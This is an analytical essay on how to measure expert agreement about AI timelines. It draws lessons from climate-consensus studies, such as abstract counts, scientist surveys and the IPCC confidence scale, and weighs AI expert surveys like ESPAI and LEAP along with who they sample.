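# Measuring expert agreement on AI timelines

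## What it means to say that experts agree about AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do every job that people do. Such forecasts bear on decisions about regulation, education and investment. Nobody can check them in advance, so decision-makers often rely on what experts think, and on statements such as "most experts expect human-level AI by 2040". Such a statement is a claim about the opinions of a group, and researchers can test it by defining the group, putting the same question to its members and reporting how far apart the answers are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009.

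### Asserted and measured consensus

A writer can also report what experts expect without saying how many experts expect it. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of the US news site Nextgov that experts say superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) "may arrive as soon as next year". That headline gives no number of experts and no probability. Because it says "may", an expert who thinks there is a 2% chance of arrival next year could accept it as readily as one who thinks the chance is 60%.

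In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, denied that experts had reached a consensus. He put the chance of "transformative AI", AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He saw "no active, robust expert consensus" for or against such figures, whereas action on climate change has one in its favor. He explained this by saying that the question belongs to no single field. It draws on AI research, neuroscience, economic history and probability theory, and no job or credential makes someone an expert on all of it. AI researchers have part of the picture, he argued, but relying on them alone would be like relying on solar energy companies to forecast climate change.

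Karnofsky denied that experts agree about AI timelines, even though he knew of a survey of AI researchers whose results, roughly 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060, were close to his own. These positions are consistent, because any set of answers has a middle, even if no two people agree, so a survey's central date by itself is not evidence of consensus. But he argued that there was no consensus because no field studies the question, and did not examine how far apart the researchers' answers were.

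Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to clarify "what the distribution of opinions actually is" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Two larger efforts have followed.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues to take part, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The latest had 1,580, and AI Impacts presents its results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

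The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025, in principle every month. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding paper, cites the lack of systematic work on the full range of views as the reason for the project.

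Surveys can show that more or fewer experts hold a view than people claim. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it does. Pillay (2024), writing about the survey in TIME, overstated this agreement by reporting that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". The median respondent also put the chance of human extinction from AI, or something comparable, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although AI Impacts notes that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

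### Agreement, calibration and being right

Experts agree when their forecasts are close together. An expert is calibrated when events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance should happen. She is right about a particular event if she thought it likely and it happened, or thought it unlikely and it did not. People often confuse these properties, but an expert or a group can have any one without the others.

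Experts can agree with each other, be well calibrated, or be right about a particular question without doing either of the other two. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each estimate the probability that AI will pass each of 20 tests by 2030, and AI then passes ten. Ana gave every test 50%. Ben gave 90% to ten tests, of which AI passed nine, and 10% to the other ten, of which it passed one. Carla gave every test 100%. Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, although they disagreed about every test. On the one test that AI passed despite Ben's 10%, Ben was wrong, as a calibrated forecaster must be in one such case out of ten. Ana leaned neither way on it, and Carla was right, although she was poorly calibrated and neither of the others agreed with her. If all three had answered as Carla did, they would have agreed completely, but none of them would have been calibrated and all of them would have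 been wrong on ten tests.

Recent AI forecasts show a milder form of shared error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. The groups that underestimated progress gave different numbers, but they erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

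Agreement can also come from a common source. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly AI good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff. Previously the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update followed an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of how fast the AI company Anthropic is now progressing. If that estimate is wrong, they will probably all have to revise their forecasts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same forecast from people who had worked separately from different data.

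Researchers can measure agreement today, but to measure calibration they need forecasts whose outcomes are already known. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field lacks such forecasts. Short-range questions resolve soon enough, but skill at those may not carry over to dates decades away. Researchers can reasonably use agreement as a substitute for accuracy only to the extent that the experts know the subject and reached their views independently. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their own respondents' knowledge, describing them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

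### Propositions and forecasts

The best-known measurement of scientific consensus, the 97% figure from climate science, concerns the proposition that humans are causing global warming. An expert can accept a proposition, reject it or be undecided, so the share who accept it is a natural measure of agreement. The share who want AI safety research to have higher priority, 70%, is the same kind of measure, though it concerns what should happen.

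An expert who has thought about when AI will reach some level usually spreads her probability over many dates rather than choosing one. Two experts can therefore agree on how likely AI is to reach that level by one date and disagree widely about another. A small invented survey will illustrate the usual terms.

An analyst wants to know when specialists expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. She starts from a list of the 20 people who spoke at a workshop on the subject. This list is her sampling frame, the list from which she draws the people she invites. She invites all 20 and three reply, which is a response rate of 15%. Each gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by certain years:

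| | by 2030 | by 2040 | by 2050 | by 2060 | by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Expert B | 25% | 50% | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Expert C | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |

Each row, plotted against the years, is a cumulative probability curve, which can rise or stay level but never fall, since a milestone that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. A quantile is the year in which the curve reaches a given probability. A's 10% quantile is 2030, and A's 75% quantile is 2050. The 50% quantile is the median, the year by which the expert thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. It is 2040 for A and B, and 2060 for C. The table does not show calibration, which the analyst could assess only with many earlier forecasts by the same people. For example, if A were well calibrated and had once given 10% to each of 40 events, about four of them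 should have happened.

Survey respondents give only a few points on a probability distribution. AI Impacts asks for three pairs of year and probability. The analyst then has to fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combine the results, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains.

A and B have the same median, but B gives the milestone more than twice the chance of arriving by 2030 that A does, and also a one-in-four chance of not arriving by 2080. To express agreement as a single percentage, like those reported for climate change, the analyst has to choose a date and a probability above which an expert counts as "expecting" the milestone. If she sets that probability at 50%, none of the three expects it by 2030, two expect it by 2040, and all three expect it by 2060, so the same answers yield a consensus of 0%, 67% or 100%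 depending on the date. "Most experts expect human-level AI by 2040" is true of this group, but it omits C's later dates and the chance B gives that the milestone will not have arrived even by 2080.

PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reduced the 2023 ESPAI to one date in this way. Grace and colleagues' combined curve gives high-level machine intelligence, the milestone in the invented survey above, a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, a closely related milestone, the combined forecast does not reach 50% until 2116.

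A LEAP result needs similar care. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a heading according to which most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". AGI here means, roughly, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. The dates apply only if that happens: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, which is 40%, and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s. (This person is a composite, because the institute took the median of each answer separately.)

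Experts can also agree on a statement because it is broad enough to fit almost any timeline. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from over 100 experts, that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

A narrow 95% confidence interval around a survey's average shows that the average was estimated precisely, but readers may mistake it for agreement among respondents. The interval around the ESPAI curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample and state that the respondents' predictions had not converged. If a million people responded, half of them sure of 2030 and half sure of 2100, an analyst would know the average almost exactly even though no respondent held that view.

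### The choices behind a measurement

Anyone who measures agreement on AI timelines has to make a series of choices, roughly in this order, and each can change the result.

1. Whom to ask. In surveys by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. An analyst who took the staff as her experts would report near-unanimity.
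2. What to make of those who do not answer. For the 2022 ESPAI, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, or 17%. The analyst has to judge whether the other 83% think alike.
3. How to word the question, including which level of ability it names and whether it asks for a year or for a probability. Better definitions will not remove all disagreement: Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.
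4. Whether the experts confer. ESPAI respondents fill in the survey individually, while other procedures let experts hear one another's reasons and revise their estimates.
5. How to combine the answers. Grace and colleagues average all the individual curves, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert.
6. How to express the disagreement that remains. A combined curve hides it, so Grace and colleagues also plot a random selection of individual forecasts.
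7. Whether every expert counts equally, or those with a better record of accuracy count for more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports superforecasters as a separate group. Their median year for AGI, on the same condition that it arrives before 2100, was 2047, three years before that of the experts.

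## How climate scientists measured agreement on human-caused warming

Climate researchers have already faced most of these choices. Their question, whether human activity caused the warming of recent decades, was easier because it was about something that had already happened. Since 2004 they have measured agreement by reading papers, surveying scientists, compiling public statements and analyzing which papers cite each other. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus on consensus*, reviewed the results and put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90% to 100%, depending on the question, the timing and the sampling. The reviewers are not neutral, since they wrote several of the studies, but they list each study's sample and wording, so readers can see why the results differ.

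### Counting positions in papers

In a pioneering 2004 study, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined whether scientific bodies' statements that humans were warming the planet hid dissent among their members. She collected 928 abstracts of papers on "global climate change" published in peer-reviewed journals between 1993 and 2003. She compared them with the position held at the time by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was likely due to greenhouse gases. Three-quarters of the papers accepted this position explicitly or implicitly, a quarter took no position, and none rejected it.

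The three-quarters figure depends on Oreskes's assumption that a paper implicitly accepted human causation if it evaluated the effects of climate change or proposed ways to limit it. John Cook and volunteers from the website Skeptical Science later coded almost the same literature, 894 abstracts, under a stricter rule. They found that 28% endorsed human causation and 72% took no position. Like Oreskes, they found no rejections.

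That recount was a small part of *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, which Cook's group published in 2013. The group searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept the 11,944 that were peer-reviewed, dealt with climate and had an abstract. Two raters independently placed each paper on a seven-level scale after reading only its title and abstract. The top level was for abstracts that explicitly said humans are the main cause of recent warming, and the bottom level was for those that explicitly said humans cause less than half of it. The middle level was for abstracts that took no position or called the cause uncertain. The two raters at first disagreed about 33% of abstracts. After comparing their reasons anonymously, they still disagreed about 16%, and a third person settled those.

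The group then merged the levels and arrived at 3,896 endorsements, 78 rejections, 40 statements of uncertainty and 7,930 abstracts with no position. An analyst can calculate at least three measures of consensus from these numbers:

| Measure | Abstracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements among abstracts that took a position | 3,896 of 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Endorsements among all abstracts | 3,896 of 11,944 | 32.6% |
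| Abstracts that did not reject human causation | 11,866 of 11,944 | 99.3% |

The first row gives the well-known 97% figure. It leaves out two-thirds of the abstracts, and a critic who includes them in the total gets about one-third from the same data. The geologist James Powell used a measure like the one in the third row, counting only explicit rejections as disagreement. *It's settled* (dana1981, 2016), a post by a member of Cook's group, reports that Powell found 99.83% of papers from 1991 to 2012 did not reject human-caused warming.

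Cook's group counted an abstract as an endorsement if it stated or implied that humans are causing warming, even without specifying how much. The 97% figure therefore does not mean that 97% of these abstracts called humans the main cause.

Whether the first or the second row is the better measure depends on why authors stay silent. An author may leave the cause of warming out of her abstract because she doubts that it is human, because it has nothing to do with her paper, or because she takes it for granted. Cook's group tried to find out by emailing 8,547 authors and asking them to rate their own papers, using the whole text. Of these, 1,200 replied (14%), and they provided usable ratings of 2,142 papers:

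| | Raters, from the abstract | Authors, from the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses human causation | 36.9% | 62.7% |
| No position or undecided | 62.5% | 35.5% |
| Rejects human causation | 0.6% | 1.8% |

More than half of the papers whose abstracts took no position did endorse human causation, according to their authors. This raised the share of endorsements among all papers from 37% to 63%. Among papers that took a position, the share was 97.2%, almost the same as in the full set of abstracts. This supports using the first row as a guide to what the authors thought, although the 86% who did not reply may have thought differently.

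### Asking scientists

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago published a survey of Earth scientists in 2009. They invited 10,257 people, mainly from a directory of geoscience faculty and government researchers in the United States, and 3,146 (30.7%) took part. They kept the survey under two minutes to encourage replies. One question was whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures", and 82% of all respondents answered yes.

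Only about 5% of the respondents were climate scientists. Doran and Zimmerman therefore singled out 79 people who gave climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. They report answers on human activity for 77 of them, and 75 (97.4%) said yes. The group is small, so even if it were a random sample of such specialists, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 91% to just under 100%. The bottom of that range is still above the 82% for all Earth scientists and far above the 47% (48 of 103) for economic geologists, who study mineral deposits.

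*Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, 2014) reported a more detailed survey. It went to about 6,550 people in 2012, and 1,868 answered the first question. Most of those invited had written papers on global warming or global climate change. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency that ran the survey, also invited about 200 people who had signed public statements critical of mainstream climate science, so that the main criticisms would be included (PBL, 2015). These critics made up almost 5% of respondents, and about half of them had never published on climate in a peer-reviewed journal.

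The researchers measured agreement in two ways, which Verheggen (2014), in *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”*, sets out. One question asked how much of the warming since the mid-20th century greenhouse gases had caused, and the researchers counted any answer above half as agreement. Another asked respondents to judge how strongly various factors had contributed. Here the researchers counted a respondent as agreeing if she considered greenhouse gases the strongest factor, or tied for strongest. Many people answered "I don't know", "unknown" or "other", especially when they had to give a quantity:

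| | How much of the warming? | How strong a factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no definite answer | 22% | 4% |
| Agreed, among all respondents | 66% | 83% |
| Agreed, among those with a definite answer | 84% | 86% |

Critics of the survey preferred the 66%. Verheggen (2015), in *PBL survey shows strong scientific consensus*, defended leaving out respondents who gave no definite answer. These respondents left 129 comments on the quantitative question, and 100 of them mentioned that it was difficult. He also imagined a survey that asked respondents to choose the exact contribution of greenhouse gases from a list running from −200% to 200% in steps of one. Almost everyone would have answered "I don't know", and dividing by all respondents would have given a consensus of a few percent, even though nobody's opinion about the climate had changed.

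Verheggen is right that experts who find a question too hard to answer should not be counted as disagreeing. But some people who answer "I don't know" are unsure whether the claim is true, and leaving them out can overstate agreement. If 90 of 100 experts answered "I don't know" and the other ten agreed with the claim, the consensus among those with an opinion would be 100%. The safest course is to publish the level of agreement both with and without the undecided answers, along with their share, as Verheggen and colleagues did.

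### Public statements and citations

In 2010, William Anderegg and colleagues measured agreement using public statements about climate change rather than a questionnaire. They studied 1,372 people who had signed such statements and counted how many climate papers each had published. Cook and colleagues report that 66% of the whole group endorsed the IPCC's conclusion that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, compared with 97% to 98% of the 200 who had published the most.

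The 66% is a poor estimate of scientific opinion because it depends on which statements the researchers collected and how many signatures each side had gathered. The figure for the 200 most published is more informative, but it also covers only people willing to take a public stand. When the study appeared, Gavin and Eric wrote on the climate science blog RealClimate that researchers use such indirect data because few scientists answer surveys. They added that researchers often do not clearly define the "consensus" they are testing.

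The fourth method analyzes citations, so no one has to judge what a paper or a person believes. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman applied it to the citations among 9,432 papers on global warming and climate from 1975 to 2008. They reasoned that when scientists disagree about a question, the literature splits into camps whose members mostly cite each other, and that these divisions fade as a consensus forms. The standard measure of such divisions is modularity, which in its basic form is the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share expected by chance. With two equally large camps, half of all citations would stay within a camp by chance, so the modularity is 0.4 if 90% do and 0.05 if 55% do.

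In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Shwed and Bearman concluded that climate scientists had reached a consensus earlier than people had thought. They gave no percentage because their method does not produce one. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), they described climate research as a spiral, in which scientists settle a question quickly and move on to new ones, whereas research on smoking in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions.

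Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method is of little value unless it distinguishes citations that support a paper from citations that attack it. Shwed and Bearman replied that someone would have to read and classify the citations, bringing back the expert judgment they had designed the method to avoid. Without that judgment, the method can detect that a dispute has faded but not what the scientists concluded. A later network study, *Clouding climate science* (Light, Theis and colleagues, 2023), found that scientists who reject the consensus do not form a coherent network among themselves, which makes it less likely that they are a rival school of thought.

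### Tol's critique and the reply

The economist Richard Tol criticized the 2013 count of abstracts in two papers. In the earlier one, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, he argued that the sample was unrepresentative and included many irrelevant papers, and that the data had failed the study's own validation test. He also argued that Cook's group had not released enough data for others to reproduce its key results, and that it had mistaken a change in the mix of papers for a change in opinion.

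He was milder in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature’* (2016), where he criticized the group for not testing whether some raters were systematically stricter than others and for not explaining how it had kept them independent. He wrote that clarifying such matters would establish the study as "our best estimate of the consensus". He did not deny that a consensus existed, and dana1981 quotes him as saying that it is "of course in the high nineties".

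Tol also compared the 97% with results from earlier studies, which by his account ranged from 7% to 100%. Cook and colleagues, who by then included several researchers from those studies, replied that he had obtained the low figures by picking out subgroups of non-experts. The 7% comes from the people in Verheggen's survey whom the researchers had labeled "unconvinced" because they had signed statements against mainstream climate science, so it cannot show how many scientists disagree. The 47% for economic geologists is different, because nobody selected them for their opinions. Rejecting that figure requires arguing that economic geologists are not experts on the causes of warming. That is plausible, but the survey data cannot settle who counts as an expert.

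In one of his analyses, Tol counted abstracts that took no position as not endorsing human causation, which brought the consensus below 35%. Cook and colleagues replied that geologists have long accepted plate tectonics and no longer say so in their papers. Powell had shown in 2015 that nearly all current papers in the field would count as having "no position". Tol's rule would therefore imply that geologists have no consensus on plate tectonics.

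This shows that silence is not evidence against a consensus, but not that it is evidence for one, since authors also don't mention theories that are irrelevant to their work. The share of the climate abstracts without a position rose by almost 0.9 percentage points a year. Authors may have stopped stating what everyone accepted, or a growing share of papers may have been on subjects unrelated to the cause of warming. The best evidence of what the silent authors thought is still their ratings of their own papers.

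Those ratings also bear on Tol's criticism that the raters, who all accepted human-caused warming, might have seen endorsements where there were none. If anything, the raters missed endorsements, since the authors reported many more than the raters had found. Both methods give about 97% endorsement among papers that take a position. But raters and authors classified many individual papers differently, so the abstract ratings are a poor guide to any one paper's position.

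### How expertise and wording change the figure

Doran and Zimmerman were not alone in finding more agreement among specialists. The review by Cook and colleagues contains several such comparisons:

| Group | Everyone surveyed | Specialists in climate or Earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Earth scientists (2009) | 82% of 3,146 | 97% of 77 |
| Authors and critics in the Dutch survey (2012) | 84% of 1,461 | 89% of 623 |
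| Members of the American Meteorological Society (2013) | 73% of 1,821 | 93% of 124 |
| Scientists at large US universities (2014) | 92% of 698 | 97% of 306 |
| Members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (2015) | 87% of 3,748 | 93% of 132 |

The obvious explanation for the agreement among climate scientists is that they know the evidence and find it convincing. Another is that people who already believe humans are warming the planet may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The surveys cannot separate these explanations because none of them followed scientists from before they specialized. The physical evidence favors the first explanation, and anyone can examine that evidence without knowing how many scientists accept it.

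The rows cannot be compared with each other because each survey defined agreement differently. For example, among the meteorologists who specialized in climate, 78% answered that the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human-caused, and another 10% thought that human and natural causes had contributed equally. A further 6% thought that too little was known to judge the size of the human contribution, but nearly all of them agreed in a follow-up question that there had been some. Agreement among these meteorologists is therefore 78% if it means that humans are the main cause, 88% if it means that humans caused at least as much as nature did, and 93% if it means that humans have contributed.

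Vague survey questions can produce low figures for agreement. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch surveyed climate scientists and reported agreement of 40% in 1996, 53% in 2003 and about 83% in 2008. These figures do not measure a trend, because the 2008 survey had a better sample and a more specific question. Cook and colleagues attribute the early figures partly to ambiguous questions and poor selection of experts. The questions did not specify a period, and even in 2008, 36% of participants understood "climate change" to mean change at any time and for any reason.

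Agreement also tends to fall as the claim gets stronger. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* cites a survey of US scientists in which 95% agreed that global warming was under way and 88% that human activities were accelerating it. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested the messages that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening and that 88% agree it is a crisis. Reporting that "97% of climate scientists agree about climate change" leaves out which claim they agree with.

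Two studies from 2021 updated the older figures. Mark Lynas and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012, found four skeptical of human causation, and concluded that agreement exceeded 99%. They counted papers that took no position in the total but not as dissent, so their figure is comparable with Powell's and not with the 97%. Krista Myers and colleagues, including Doran and Cook, repeated the 2009 survey with 2,780 Earth scientists. Of all respondents, 91% agreed that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, as did 98.7% of the 153 whose climate expertise the researchers had independently confirmed. Agreement among Earth scientists as a whole was higher than in 2009, even though the new question was stricter than the old one, which covered only whether human activity was a significant factor.

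### The IPCC's scale for evidence and agreement

The IPCC asks its report authors to rate scientific agreement on a finding as low, medium or high, rather than express it as a share of papers or people. They separately rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. From these two ratings they derive their confidence in the finding, on five levels from very low to very high. Confidence is greatest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high.

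Rating evidence and agreement separately distinguishes cases that a single percentage would not. Experts may agree despite little evidence, perhaps because they all rely on the same few studies. They may also disagree despite a great deal of evidence, because they interpret it differently. More data would help in the first case but might not in the second.

When authors can put a probability on an outcome, they use fixed terms for it. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Probability is separate from confidence. An author may be highly confident that an event has a 50% chance, as with a coin toss, or may choose 50% because she has almost no evidence.

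The authors reach these ratings by discussion rather than by vote. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, writes that working groups meet repeatedly and that their reports may set out alternative interpretations when members cannot agree. He also describes the criticism that, because scientists agree more easily on expected outcomes, reports that aim for consensus may leave out or play down extreme possibilities, which policymakers also need to know about.

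### What carries over to AI timelines

Counting papers would work badly for AI timelines. Most AI papers don't forecast when AI will reach human level, and their silence is no evidence of what the researchers expect. A geologist who studies earthquakes relies on plate tectonics even if she never mentions it, but a researcher can improve an image classifier without assuming anything about when machines will be able to do every job. The papers that do contain forecasts would come mostly from people who find the question important enough to write about, and these people may expect earlier dates than their colleagues do.

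The age of papers is also a problem for measuring agreement on AI timelines. Cook's group could combine 21 years of abstracts because their authors were all discussing roughly the same warming. But a 2015 paper that put human-level AI in 2060 reflects what its author knew then, and she may have changed her mind several times since.

Even a large literature full of explicit forecasts would not yield a figure like the 97%, because the share of endorsements would depend on the date and probability the analyst chose, as it did for the three invented experts. Climate researchers treat forecasts differently from propositions. Besides its questions about causes, the PBL survey asked respondents for a range that had a 66% probability of containing the rise in sea level by 2100, with a lower and an upper bound. Only about 60% of those still taking part gave both bounds, and some appear to have answered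 in meters although the form asked for centimeters. PBL published the distribution of answers rather than a percentage in agreement. For the melting of ice sheets, researchers have gone further and combined probability distributions from selected experts. Questions about AI timelines are much more like these than like the question of what caused past warming.

Public statements are a poor source too. Open letters about AI mostly concern its risks and what governments should do about them, and people with very different timelines can sign the same letter. Citation analysis could not produce a date, but it might show whether forecasters who agree relied on the same few sources.

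Of the methods used for climate, surveys carry over best to AI timelines. Based on the climate surveys, analysts should publish the share of respondents who gave no definite answer, show how the result changes without them, and report results separately by type of expertise. But greater agreement among specialists would be harder to interpret for AI than for climate, because it is fairly clear who specializes in the causes of warming, while no field specializes in AI timelines. The people closest to the technology also often work for companies that are betting on rapid progress.

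The IPCC's scale is useful for AI timelines because it does not require experts to accept or reject a proposition. An author who applied it to a forecast such as "a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050" would probably have to rate the evidence as limited, since hardly any long-range AI forecasts have come due. The wide spread of survey answers also suggests low agreement. The author could still publish the 50%, but would have to label it low confidence, so readers would know not to treat it like the IPCC's findings on the causes of warming.

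### A proposal to build consensus at NeurIPS

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, wants AI researchers to adopt more of the IPCC's approach. He argues that many people produce evidence about AI, and that the *International AI Safety Report* summarizes it well, but that there is no established process by which AI researchers form a consensus on questions of policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, should provide one. (He wrote this before the United Nations created its own scientific panel on AI, which takes some inspiration from the IPCC.)

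He recommends three inexpensive trials. NeurIPS could set up a standing working group that would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. It could open a track for papers that help build consensus, such as surveys of researchers' views and analyses of conflicting evidence. It could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey the community before and after the conference.

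Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for this to work. He accepts that they disagree immensely, citing some experts who claim that AI will entirely displace human labor by 2027 and others who consider it an important but normal technology. He gives three answers. Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and reached consensus only through sustained effort. People who disagree about fundamentals can still find common ground, for example on the need for better ways to measure AI. They can also agree on procedures for reducing their uncertainty.

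The comparison with climate science is the weakest of these answers for timelines. Climate scientists came to agree as measurements of the atmosphere and oceans accumulated, and they could check their explanations against warming that had already occurred. Researchers who disagree about 2050 cannot check their forecasts that way until much closer to the date, and Bommasani does not claim that they could. He suggests starting with which tests of AI models to trust and how to decide which models a law should cover, neither of which requires a long-range forecast.

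His other two answers apply more directly to timelines. Researchers who expect human-level AI in 2030 and researchers who expect it in 2080 could agree on how to define it and on which developments over the next two years would support each view. This wouldn't bring their forecasts closer together, but it would give them a shared way to find out who was more accurate.

Surveying researchers before and after a debate would also be informative. If their forecasts moved closer together, they might have learned from each other's arguments or followed the most confident speakers. The survey taken beforehand would better measure how far they agree independently.

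## Who is asked and who answers

A survey can at best describe the people on its list. No field specializes in AI timelines, so each research team has had to make its own list.

### Sampling frames

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The rule for inclusion is public, and nobody had to judge who counts as an expert. The list represents people who recently published technical AI research, from doctoral students to heads of laboratories. It leaves out people who build AI systems at companies but don't publish.

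The exact choice of venues seems to matter little for HLMI forecasts. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues used in 2023. In the 2023 survey, people who had published at either of those two and people who had published only at the other four gave dates about three months apart for a 50% chance of HLMI. Forecasts were also similar across groups in an older comparison. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, cites a survey in which the AI researcher Toby Walsh put almost the same question to other specialists. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2061 in the first ESPAI's combined forecast.

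*What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL), used a much broader sampling frame. The team started from 43,325 papers that appeared in four AI categories of the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team wrote to 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The frame includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involves AI.

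*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report from a UCL team's survey of AI researchers, describes the survey as the largest to date but contains no timelines. The closest question was whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable. 51% agreed that it is and 24% disagreed. The team did not define the term or mention a date, so a researcher who expects it in 2030 and one who expects it in 2300 could both have agreed.

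Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organized; participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; and the 100 most cited authors in AI. People who attend conferences on general intelligence tend to think that the field should pursue it. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, against 2050 for the most cited authors. The median for all 170 was also 2040, but it is hard to say whose opinion that figure represents. The four separate medians are more useful because the combined one depends on how large the groups happened to be and how many of their members replied.

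The Forecasting Research Institute selects LEAP's experts itself, so it can include economists and policy researchers, whom a list of people who publish AI papers would miss. It also surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the forecast is more likely to mean that they changed their minds. But LEAP's results describe the panel, and applying them to all economists or all computer scientists requires trusting the institute's selection. The panelists have also agreed to answer forecasting questions regularly, which most of their colleagues might not want to do.

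Some surveys cover people much closer to the subject. A survey of AI safety leaders, who run organizations that work to reduce the dangers of AI, would reach people who have thought about timelines for years. Many of them chose this work because they expected powerful AI fairly soon, so their early dates would partly reflect who enters the field. Anthropic's survey of its own staff about Nobel-level discoveries has a similar problem. The staff know unreleased models and see progress before outsiders do, but they also chose to join a company that is betting on rapid progress, and they gain financially if others believe in it. Their answers are good evidence of what people at Anthropic think but weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

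Surveys can handle such differences by recruiting several groups and reporting them separately. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, separates people working in academia, industry and AI safety, partly because those already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. With only 111 participants, though, each group is small.

### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

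Forecasting HLMI requires some idea of how today's methods could improve, which AI researchers have, but also estimates of how much computing power will cost and how much money investors will provide. ESPAI respondents estimated how AI would have progressed over the previous decade if various inputs had grown more slowly. They estimated that a slower fall in the price of computing, which most AI researchers do not study, would have held AI back the most.

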